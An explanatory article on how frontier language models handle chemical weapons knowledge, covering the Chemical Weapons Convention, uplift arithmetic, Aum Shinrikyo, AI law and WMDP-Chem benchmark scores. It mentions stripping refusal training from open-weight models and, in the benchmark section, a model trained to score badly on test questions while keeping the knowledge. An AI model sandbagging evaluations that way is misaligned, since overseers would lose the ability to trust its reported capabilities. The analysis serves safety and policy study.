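# Chemical weapons knowledge in frontier language models and why detailed instructions are withheld

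## Chemical weapons, dual-use chemistry and how a language model is restricted

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, can explain most of what a university chemistry course covers, and some of that is relevant to chemical weapons. The companies that build these models generally let them discuss chemical weapons in outline, including the history of chemical warfare, how a nerve agent acts on the body, and the treaties that forbid such weapons. They try to stop the models from giving detailed instructions for making or using one. Whether that restriction makes sense and whether it works depend partly on how the law defines a chemical weapon and partly on what a model has learned.

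### A weapon by purpose

The treaty governing chemical weapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty, which has 193 states as parties according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals, their precursors (the substances that react to form them), munitions and devices designed to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions. Each of these counts as a weapon on its own, even when stored separately. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes.

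Taken alone, that definition would class many medicines as chemical weapons. So the Convention exempts chemicals intended for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and lists those purposes: industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. The exemption applies only if the types and quantities of chemical fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that claims to do research but holds far more of a chemical than its research could use fails that condition, whatever its stated intentions.

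Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is the treaty's default, so a use is lawful only if it serves a permitted purpose. The drafters also wanted the ban to cover chemicals not yet invented, which no list could do.

Under this criterion, police may use tear gas against a riot at home, but an army may not use the same substance as a method of warfare. In November 2026 the United Kingdom accused Russia of using it that way in Ukraine. The accusation, made in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, relies on a Ukrainian national investigation. According to the statement, the OPCW's secretariat had confirmed that the investigation's methodology met its standards, but the OPCW had not yet identified those responsible itself,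 and the United Kingdom was asking it to do so.

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, and its *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what states should consider when placing a chemical on each. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and have either a history as weapons or a high potential for prohibited use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that may have served as weapons but that industry may produce on a large scale. Some entries cover families of related molecules, so there are many more scheduled chemicals than entries. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from the NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, reports that states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023.

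The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention exist for verification. They determine which chemicals states must declare and where inspectors should look, not the full scope of the ban. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that a chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on a schedule. A language model that only checked requests for scheduled names would therefore miss unscheduled chemicals intended as weapons, and would also refuse a law student who asked what Schedule 1 is.

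### Why the same chemistry serves medicine, farming and industry

Dual-use chemicals, equipment and knowledge have peaceful applications but can also be used in weapons. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, and manufacturers use it to make plastics, but armies also used it as a weapon in the First World War.

Chemical weapons and civilian products overlap in how they work as well as in the substances they use. Nerve agents block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger between nerve cells. Many insecticides block the same enzyme in insects, and several drugs for Alzheimer's disease inhibit it more gently in people. Pharmacologists, agricultural chemists and weapons chemists therefore share some of the same theory. Nitrogen mustard, which armies developed as a blister agent, became one of the earliest cancer drugs.

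For this reason the Convention leaves most chemistry unrestricted. According to UK government guidance on inspections (2016), member states keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, while the OPCW monitors dual-use industrial chemicals to prevent anyone diverting them into weapons. The revised OPCW budget for 2027, which the United Kingdom supported in its November statement, restores inspections under Article VI, which covers permitted activities, to 241 a year. The treaty binds states, but it also reaches individuals because every member must pass laws making the prohibited conduct a crime, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes.

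A purpose test suits inspectors, who can visit a plant, read its records and compare its stocks with its declared business. It works poorly for a language model, because a toxicology student and a would-be poisoner can type the same request, and the model has little means of checking any reasons they give. This is probably the main reason developers set limits largely by the kind and detail of help requested, and only partly by the user's stated purpose.

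### Facts, procedures, skill and materials

"Knowing how to make" something can mean several different things. A school titration, in which a pupil measures how acidic a sample of vinegar is, illustrates the differences.

The pupil needs some facts, namely that acids and bases neutralize each other and that an indicator changes color when the neutralization is complete. She also needs a written procedure, in this case a worksheet with the steps in order and a list of what to record. She needs practical skill to slow down as the end point approaches, tell a passing flush of color from a lasting one, and notice an air bubble that will spoil the reading. Most pupils overshoot on their first attempt even if all of this is on the worksheet. Finally, she needs materials, here glassware and a solution of known strength, which the school must have available.

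Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out the steps of a task in order and correct errors, as opposed to knowing facts about the task. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by doing that written instructions may not convey. The worksheet contains only the procedural knowledge its author managed to write down.

Language models blur the line between a written procedure and practical skill because they can respond to problems as they arise. A pupil can tell a chat model that her flask has turned dark pink and get a diagnosis of what went wrong, which a worksheet cannot provide and which would otherwise require a teacher beside her. The model still cannot see the flask unless she sends a picture, and it cannot steady her hand. Specialists disagree about how much of a weapon-maker's skill could be taught this way.

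A working group of 15 members, drawn from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, universities and industry, spent 2025 studying how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that illicit production of highly toxic chemicals has historically required extensive tacit knowledge, which chemists build up through troubleshooting and scaling up. It lists access to precursors, specialized equipment and supply chains as further barriers. The group also thinks that the barriers may shift. Software for planning chemical syntheses can lower the technical hurdles at the planning stage, and automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet could reduce the reliance on human skill. Both claims concern specialized systems more than chat models, and the group notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research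 settings.

Some arithmetic shows why it matters which barrier a tool lowers. Suppose that a task needs all four possessions, and that the chance of having each, given the ones before it, is 0.9 for the facts, 0.8 for the procedure, 0.3 for the skill and 0.5 for the materials. (The figures are invented, and the task may as well be the titration.) The chance of success is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.108, or about 11 percent.

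A perfect worksheet raises the second factor to 1 and the product to 13.5 percent. Doubling the skill instead raises the product to 21.6 percent, while perfect facts alone raise it only to 12 percent. In real projects the factors can change together, since a better procedure may require less skill or different materials. But the calculation explains why even an impressive command of facts is, by itself, weak evidence of what a person could do with a model.

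### How a model learns chemistry and how it learns to refuse

A language model acquires chemistry as a by-product of learning to predict text. Its developer assembles an enormous collection of writing, including textbooks, journal articles, encyclopedias and web pages, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average of

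−log p(next token | the text before it).

The training loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. After "an acid and a base react to form a salt and", for example, the model should give "water" a high probability. Nobody programs this in as a rule, but a model can predict chemical writing well over millions of passages only if its parameters capture many of the regularities in chemistry.

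The glossary of the working group's report describes a large language model as a program that applies knowledge bases and inference rules to imitate human experts. That description fits an expert system, an older kind of software, rather than a language model. An engineer can find and delete entries in an expert system, but a language model's knowledge of chemistry is spread over its parameters, and what bears on weapons is entangled with what bears on medicines and pesticides. Developers can leave selected documents out of the training text, but leaving out chemistry as a whole would make the model useless to chemists.

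Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that its parameters allow it to produce the right answer fairly reliably across different wordings of the question.

A model learns to refuse after it has learned to predict text. The developer trains it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, which makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. The preferred reply is usually a helpful answer, but for prohibited requests it is a refusal, perhaps with an offer of safer information. This training changes what the model tends to write in a given situation, but does not remove its knowledge of chemistry.

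A refusal is poor evidence of whether a model has the knowledge requested, because a model may refuse a request whether or not it could have met it. A model that complies may still write something fluent but wrong.

To measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, testers use a helpful-only model, which answers every request either because nobody trained it to refuse or because someone has removed that training. Developers can keep such versions in-house. Without one, testers couldn't tell from a low score on a hazardous topic whether the model was weak at chemistry or had refused to answer.

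An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter on suitable hardware. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers or through a chosen partner, and can monitor accounts, add protections and withdraw access. A developer that has published weights can do none of this for the copies other people hold. If an owner alters a copy until it no longer refuses, it becomes a helpful-only model outside the developer's control.

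Many developers add a classifier as a further safeguard on the models they host. The classifier, which is either a separate program or a component that reads the model's internal state, checks whether a request or an answer is prohibited. It can stop an exchange that the model would have continued. It can also block a legitimate request, such as a question from a hospital toxicologist, which is called a false refusal. A stricter setting generally blocks more prohibited requests but also more legitimate ones.

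### Does it know, will it say, would it work?

What finally matters for safety is uplift: how much a model adds to what a person could achieve with other available sources. One can write it as a difference,

uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with the other sources alone).

If 40 percent of a class complete a titration with textbooks and a search engine, and 55 percent do so when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. That figure applies only to that class and those resources. Practiced chemists might gain nothing because nearly all of them would succeed anyway, while beginners with a poor library might gain a great deal. Uplift can even be negative, when the model confidently makes a mistake that people would have avoided by using the textbook. An accurate, detailed and alarming answer may therefore add little if the same material was already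 easy to find.

Evidence about models and chemical weapons bears on three separate questions. The first is whether the model has the relevant chemical knowledge. The second is whether it will give that knowledge to a particular user with its safeguards in place. The third is whether the answer would work, meaning that it is correct, complete enough and usable by the person who asked. Testing a model with its refusals switched off provides evidence on the first question. Counting refused requests provides evidence on the second, but doesn't measure the quality of any answers the model gave.

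What a model knows, how often it refuses, and whether its instructions would work can vary independently. A model may do well in the examination, refuse nearly everything, and leave out what a beginner would most need when it does comply, while a weaker one may refuse nothing and be wrong throughout. Whether the instructions would work is the question closest to the harm itself, but it is also the hardest to settle, because the direct test would be to follow them and make a weapon.

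## Why instructions are withheld when facts are not

Nobody can test a model's weapon instructions by following them, so the case for withholding them rests largely on what stopped people who tried to make such weapons without a model. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, observes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials, specialized facilities and human expertise. A language model can't supply materials or a laboratory, but it may be able to supply some of the expertise, which is probably easiest to pass on as a working procedure. By contrast, a general account of how a nerve agent affects the body brings a would-be attacker hardly any closer to a weapon.

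Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, because carrying out such an attack takes special knowledge and wanting to does not. If he is right, even a small reduction in the skill required could matter a good deal, since some people already want to harm many others and lack only the means. But the argument holds only if expertise was scarce and text can pass it from one person to another, and analysts dispute both assumptions.

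### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, ran the best-known chemical and biological weapons program outside any government. It had money and expertise that few terrorist groups have. Published estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. Its recruits included university-trained scientists, and the head of its chemical work had a graduate degree in chemistry. Accounts differ on the size of the chemical program but commonly put it at dozens of staff and tens of millions of dollars.

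Results still came slowly. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. Its attacks that year had so little effect that nobody noticed them. By 1992 it had switched to another biological agent, which it released over a neighborhood in 1993 without harming anyone. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. In June 1994 members killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and on March 20, 1995 they released sarin in the Tokyo subway. According to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, thirteen people eventually died in Tokyo and more than 5,500 were injured.

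The fullest study of the program, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), concentrates on the difficulties the sect ran into. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the research rested on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the first edition in 2011, he said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which carries the remark, summarizes the study as finding chemical weapons the more viable and accessible option for terrorists. Miotto's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* likewise attributes the sect's biological failure mainly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

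A lack of expertise limited both Aum's biological and chemical programs, but in different ways. The sect's biologists lacked hands-on skill that money could not buy. Its chemists had relevant training, so written knowledge and practice were enough for them to kill people, although the effort took years and a budget that few groups could match.

Danzig's remark is also limited to people who are appropriately trained. Someone with no chemistry training might fail even with an excellent recipe, and a specialist could reconstruct much of a recipe from the scientific literature. Withholding instructions should therefore make the most difference to people who have some chemistry training but do not specialize in this area. Anthropic wrote its CB-1 threshold around people with basic technical training, who are roughly this group.

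One sect is weak evidence for any of this. NTI stresses that analysts have few cases to work from. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) report in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that the US government in 2024 stopped funding a University of Maryland database on attempts by violent groups to get or use such weapons, and that its team can no longer maintain it. Aum also worked before most people had internet access, and a group with similar chemists today would find much more to read, with or without a language model.

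### Whether words can carry skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written help may add little, because a protocol records only what its writers could put into words. Her main example comes from the Soviet biological weapons program. An institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, whose staff needed five years to make it. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and fitting the protocol to the new site took years of further experiments. Missing information is a poor explanation for the delay, since the staff were professionals with state support and a correct protocol.

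She also thinks that people who expect AI to remove this barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that nobody has yet written down. Scientists do pass on such tips as they talk at the bench, but individuals also have habits they are unaware of. A team holds knowledge that no single member has, and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. The way an organization divides work can help people learn or prevent them from learning, and covert programs tend to organize themselves badly for learning because they are trying to avoid detection. A beginner who asks a model for help also cannot tell a correct answer from a confidently stated error. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes a similar case for biology, tracing laboratory skill to mentorship and even muscle memory.

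Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, think that this reasoning has made safety assessments complacent. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate, so any piece of it that someone has articulated is no longer tacit. They propose breaking the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and asking whether a model can put useful guidance for each one into words.

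Brent and McKelvey support the proposal with two kinds of evidence. One is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a scientist's commentary on the RAND paper, summarizes their reading of the case, in which a man without scientific training learned from online sources, chose among alternatives as circumstances required, and overcame repeated unexpected problems. The other is a set of dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology task. Brent and McKelvey judge the models' guidance accurate and conclude that such systems can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

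The Norwegian case is the closest thing to chemical evidence in the dispute, and it is mixed. It suggests that a patient amateur can get through difficult chemistry by reading and trying again. But the Norwegian man did so in 2011 without a language model, so the case does not show how much a model would have added. He also made an explosive, which is not a chemical weapon under the Convention. Finally, the case was chosen because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up, so it is weak evidence of how likely success is.

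The dialogues directly conflict with Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. She argues that even if a model's instructions contained no errors, they would still be only explicit information, which confers no skill. Showing that a model's text is accurate therefore cannot settle the disagreement. A trial comparing people doing the same work with and without a model could settle it. Harvard's Belfer Center has in effect already sided with Brent and McKelvey, holding that models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience, but that too is a judgment about biology.

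Most of this literature is about biology, and it applies unevenly to chemistry. Ouagrham-Gormley relies partly on contamination and on the sensitivity of living agents to handling, and that part of her argument is weaker for chemical agents. Her points about local conditions, scaling up and the number of separate stages between a substance and a weapon apply better. Together with Danzig's contrast, this makes the skeptical position somewhat weaker for chemical weapons than for biological ones, which is a reason to be more careful with detailed chemical procedures than the biological argument alone would suggest.

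The automated laboratories that the OPCW working group studied could make part of the dispute irrelevant, because machines do the skilled work. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organizations offering cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order online. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next. The group describes AI agents that can pursue a broad goal for long periods with little human guidance. It also cites assessments that AI and automation may "deskill" complex tasks, opening them to people without the training they used to require. Together, these systems could in principle let someone design and produce a complex molecule without handling chemicals or operating equipment.

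The group notes, however, that cost, intellectual property and safety concerns make the future of self-driving laboratories hard to predict, and it cites a review that found the security concerns manageable if people act on them early. The operator of a cloud laboratory can also check the customer's identity, screen the order and keep a log. Someone using one would need a company's permission, which it can refuse, rather than a skill that takes years to learn. That obstacle may be easier or harder to get around than a lack of skill, depending almost entirely on how the company runs its checks.

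Detection would also change. Investigators have long watched for unusual purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory activity. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that generative AI leaves the physical constraints in place but moves early learning into conversations with a model, which those methods do not detect. The OPCW group similarly notes that purchase records may give only a partial picture when people design on a computer and use someone else's automated laboratory for the handling.

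### A rule for one kind of request

A developer cannot judge each asker's character, so it has to choose a policy for each kind of request. Let p be the share of people making the request who mean harm, u the added chance of an attack if such a person gets the answer, H the harm an attack would do, and b the benefit of the answer to a legitimate asker. Answering then has an expected cost of p × u × H per request, and withholding gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p) × b. The developer should withhold when

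p × u × H > (1 − p) × b.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one asker in 100,000 means harm and that an attack would do $10 billion of damage, counting deaths and injuries in money. If the answer raises a malicious asker's chance of carrying out an attack by 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of answering is

0.00001 × 0.0001 × $10,000,000,000 = $10 a request.

If the answer raises that chance by only 1 in 10 million, the cost is

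0.00001 × 0.0000001 × $10,000,000,000 = $0.01 a request.

Because p is tiny, the right-hand side of the rule is almost equal to b. The developer should give the first answer only if it is worth more than about $10 to a typical legitimate asker, and the second if it is worth more than about a cent.

Textbook facts resemble the second case. A nursing student who asks how nerve agents act saves a few minutes of looking it up in a textbook, which is worth more than a cent. An attacker saves the same few minutes and is hardly any closer to an attack. A working procedure for a weapon gives an attacker more uplift and honest askers little benefit, because historians, emergency doctors and treaty lawyers can do nearly all of their work from the outline. The few chemists who lawfully make such substances can consult colleagues and official channels.

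Both u and b must count only what the model adds. It would be inconsistent to say that an attacker gains nothing because the library has the answer, but credit the student with the answer's full value.

The rule also explains why some chemistry is hard to classify. Solving it for u gives the uplift at which withholding begins to pay:

u = (1 − p) × b ÷ (p × H).

With the same invented values of p and H, a model should give an answer worth $1 to a legitimate asker unless it adds more than about 1 in 100,000 to an attacker's chances. It should give an answer that saves an industrial chemist $50 unless it adds more than about 1 in 2,000. Detailed help with pesticide or drug chemistry can have both a high b and a u well above zero, and false refusals do the most harm there. A developer can also allow partial answers by applying the rule to each added layer of detail and stopping before the extra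 risk outweighs the extra benefit.

The share p can also vary by request. Suppose that one user in a million means harm and is 100 times as likely as anyone else to ask for a complete procedure. About 1 in 10,000 of the people who ask for one would then be malicious. At the higher uplift used above, this raises the expected cost from $1 for users in general to $100 for those who ask. Asking for operational detail is weak evidence of harmful intent, even though most people who do it are curious or are testing the model.

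None of these inputs is known, and errors in them multiply. If p, u and H are each ten times too high in the $10 estimate, the true cost is one cent. If each is ten times too low, it is $10,000. For the one-cent estimate, the same errors could put the true cost anywhere from a thousandth of a cent to $10. Any true cost between one cent and $10 is therefore compatible with both estimates.

Comparing requests is more reliable than estimating their costs in dollars. When two requests come from similar people and involve the same kind of attack, p and H cancel, and the ratio of their expected costs equals the ratio of their uplifts, which is 1,000 in the example. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a working procedure is riskier than a textbook fact, even with little idea of either one's expected cost.

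Several years without an attack would not show which guess was right. Even at the higher uplift, a million answered requests would lead on average to one-thousandth of an extra attack (1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.0001 = 0.001). It would take a billion answered requests to cause one extra attack on average, and even then an investigator might never learn that a model had helped. The estimate of u therefore has to come from trials and tests.

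The formula scores each answer alone, although several answers that look harmless separately may add up to a procedure. It also treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a certain loss with the same expected harm, while many people think a society should accept a larger certain loss to avoid the catastrophe. Accounting for either omission calls for more caution than the formula alone would justify. But a developer that inflates p out of fear will be too cautious, which harms its legitimate users.

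### The objection that everything is already online

Refusing to give information may seem pointless if a library or search engine offers it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that, on the evidence then available, public language models did not meaningfully raise the risk that someone could plan and conduct a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had reached much the same view in January 2024.

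Both judgments concern models that developers have since far surpassed, so they are a poor guide to current systems. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. Outsiders have few ways to check this, because governments and companies keep key evidence confidential to prevent misuse, and direct tests are often too dangerous.

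Information can also be online without being usable. Relevant material may be scattered through specialist publications, assume background that a beginner lacks, or contain mistakes that only an expert would catch. A tutor selects, corrects and organizes such material and answers questions about it, and people pay for this help even when they already own the books. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia entry protects nobody, but a model that refuses to tutor someone in weapon-making withholds help that the encyclopedia doesn't provide.

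A careful critic can accept all of that, including that a model is a good tutor, and still object that nobody has shown that tutoring changes the outcome. Making a weapon also takes materials, facilities and practical skill, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no detailed theory or data connecting better information with a greater risk across the whole process. A person too impatient to search the literature will probably not persist through months of failed work either. A more persistent person can find the material, or download an open-weight model that refuses nothing. On this view, refusals mainly burden honest users, and in the terms of the rule, u is close to zero for everyone who matters while b is not.

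*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, gives three replies to this version of the objection, again about biology. The first is that equipment and materials may become easier to get. The second is that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome the other obstacles. The third is that, to a first approximation, knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even while other obstacles remain. The first reply is a forecast, and the third mostly restates what the critic denies. The second is stronger because it means that the obstacles are not independent. Knowledge can reduce the need for skill or open another route to materials, so a critic who treats information as one fixed requirement among several will underestimate what it adds.

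The case for withholding instructions also depends on how much legitimate users lose from a refusal. If the last layer of detail in a weapon procedure is worth only five cents to a typical legitimate asker, withholding it is justified once the uplift u exceeds about 1 in 2 million, given the same invented figures as before. A critic would have to show that u is lower than that, or that legitimate users lose more than they appear to. Refusals can be worthwhile if they stop some of the less persistent attackers, even though no refusal can stop the most persistent.

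The objection is therefore sound for textbook facts. It would hold for instructions only if they provided almost no uplift, which the critics have not shown. If trials found that people with a good model did no better than people with a search engine, the case for withholding instructions would be much weaker.

Arnold and Mauroni argue that a possible scenario is not necessarily plausible, and that imagined AI-enabled weapons draw official attention away from real ones, such as the chemical agent Russia is using in Ukraine. This is a serious criticism of how governments use money and expertise. It applies less to a refusal policy, because refusing to write a weapon procedure doesn't divert money from chemical defense.

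### What the law requires

No major law on frontier models lists the chemistry questions that a model must refuse. The rules place duties on states or companies and leave developers to decide what their models withhold.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to pass criminal laws against chemical weapons work by people and companies on its territory and by its nationals abroad. The forbidden acts include assisting anyone, in any way, to make or use a chemical weapon. National law would determine whether a developer could be guilty of assistance because of something its model wrote, and criminal courts usually consider what the accused knew or intended.

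The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as its working group acknowledged in March 2026. Many of the group's 16 recommendations concern the organization's own work, such as software for processing states' declarations and simulations for training inspectors. Several bear on misuse. The group wants the OPCW to:

- keep monitoring AI and automated laboratories after the group's one-year mandate;
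- maintain a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools open to the public without any verification;
- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers;
- draw up indicators that would help national authorities recognize misuse, whether deliberate or accidental.

The group also discusses measures such companies could adopt themselves, including identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. These proposals do not legally bind any developer.

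California's SB 53 puts duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a chemical weapon. The Tokyo attack would probably have met the threshold through its serious injuries, though not through its deaths alone.

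Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

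SB 53 also includes part of the "already online" objection. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This exclusion plainly covers a textbook fact. Whether it covers a procedure that a model has assembled from scattered public fragments and corrected is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether the fragments are "substantially similar" to the whole procedure.

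In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends a federal definition of catastrophic risk in line with that of California's SB 53, but it leaves chemical weapons off the list of risks that developers would have to test for. The list covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic says it chose risks where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier systems in the near term, and that the list may change. If Congress adopted the list and displaced state law, federal law could require less testing for chemical weapons than California does. Anthropic opposes displacing state law without a strong federal regime, and would limit any preemption to functions that Congress expressly takes over.

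New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it covers help with chemical weapons among other dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that, before it was signed, the bill applied only where harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

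In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, a year later. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, and reduce them to an acceptable level before release. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

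## What knowledge tests show that models know

Developers that have to assess chemical risk before a release commonly begin with a multiple-choice test. Such a test costs little, gives every model the same questions, and can be marked without a chemist. It measures what a model knows, but not whether the model would share that knowledge or whether a user could act on it. Amazon, Reflection AI, SpaceXAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all published scores on the same test, WMDP-Chem.

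### What WMDP-Chem asks

WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, has 408 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. A consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners created the whole WMDP benchmark, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). Subject experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked them, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The topics range from general chemistry to the production, purchase and use of hazardous substances. They include explosives as well as chemical weapons, so part of every score concerns substances that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover.

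A public exam on how to make a chemical weapon would spread the knowledge it was meant to measure. The test's makers therefore removed the most sensitive material and asked proxy questions about knowledge that is a prerequisite for it, closely related to it, or a component of it. A driving theory test also relies on proxies. It asks about road signs and stopping distances because those are easy to examine on paper, and the examiner hopes that people who know them are more likely to drive well.

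The benchmark works as a proxy only if a model that can answer questions about the neighboring chemistry is also more likely to have learned what the benchmark's makers left out. This is plausible, because models learn both from much the same literature. The benchmark was also meant to help researchers develop "unlearning", a family of methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. But the proxy could fail if a developer trained a model to do badly on the benchmark's questions while leaving related knowledge in place.

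### How testers score it

Reflection AI, which makes the open-weight model Beam, never lets the model write an answer. Its software presents a question, the four options and a cue for the answer, and then reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's choice:

choice = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} that maximizes log p(ℓ | question and options).

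The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's letter matches the answer key.

Other testers let the model write out its answer, and some let it reason at length first. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports WMDP-Chem scores for three models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3 to 75.3 percent, Qwen-3-32B's from 60.3 to 67.2, and Qwen-3-8B's from 54.7 to 61.8. A five-point gap between two developers' scores may therefore reflect only a difference in test method.

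Guessing also inflates scores, since a model that knew nothing would still get about 25 percent. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score s is then

s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, which gives k = (4s − 1) ÷ 3.

The highest score in these documents belongs to Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI launched on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives 87.3 percent, or about 356 of the 408 questions. Corrected for guessing, this is

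(4 × 0.873 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83, or about 83 percent.

Because the test has only 408 questions, the score depends slightly on which ones its makers happened to choose. The standard error is √(0.873 × 0.127 ÷ 408), or about 1.65 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about 3 points either way.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but test-takers can often rule out an option or two. If Grok 4.5 could always narrow an unknown question to two options, it would need to know only about 75 percent of the answers to score 87.3 percent, so the corrected figure is best read as a rough upper estimate.

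### Recent scores

| Who answered | Source | Conditions | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Shanghai AI Lab | no outside resources | 43.3% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shanghai AI Lab | written answer | 53.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shanghai AI Lab | written answer | 79.4% | 73% |
| Nova Premier | Krishna and colleagues | multiple choice, otherwise unspecified | 66% | 55% |
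| Beam | Reflection AI | letter probabilities, no reasoning | 62.4% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | high reasoning effort | 87.3% | 83% |

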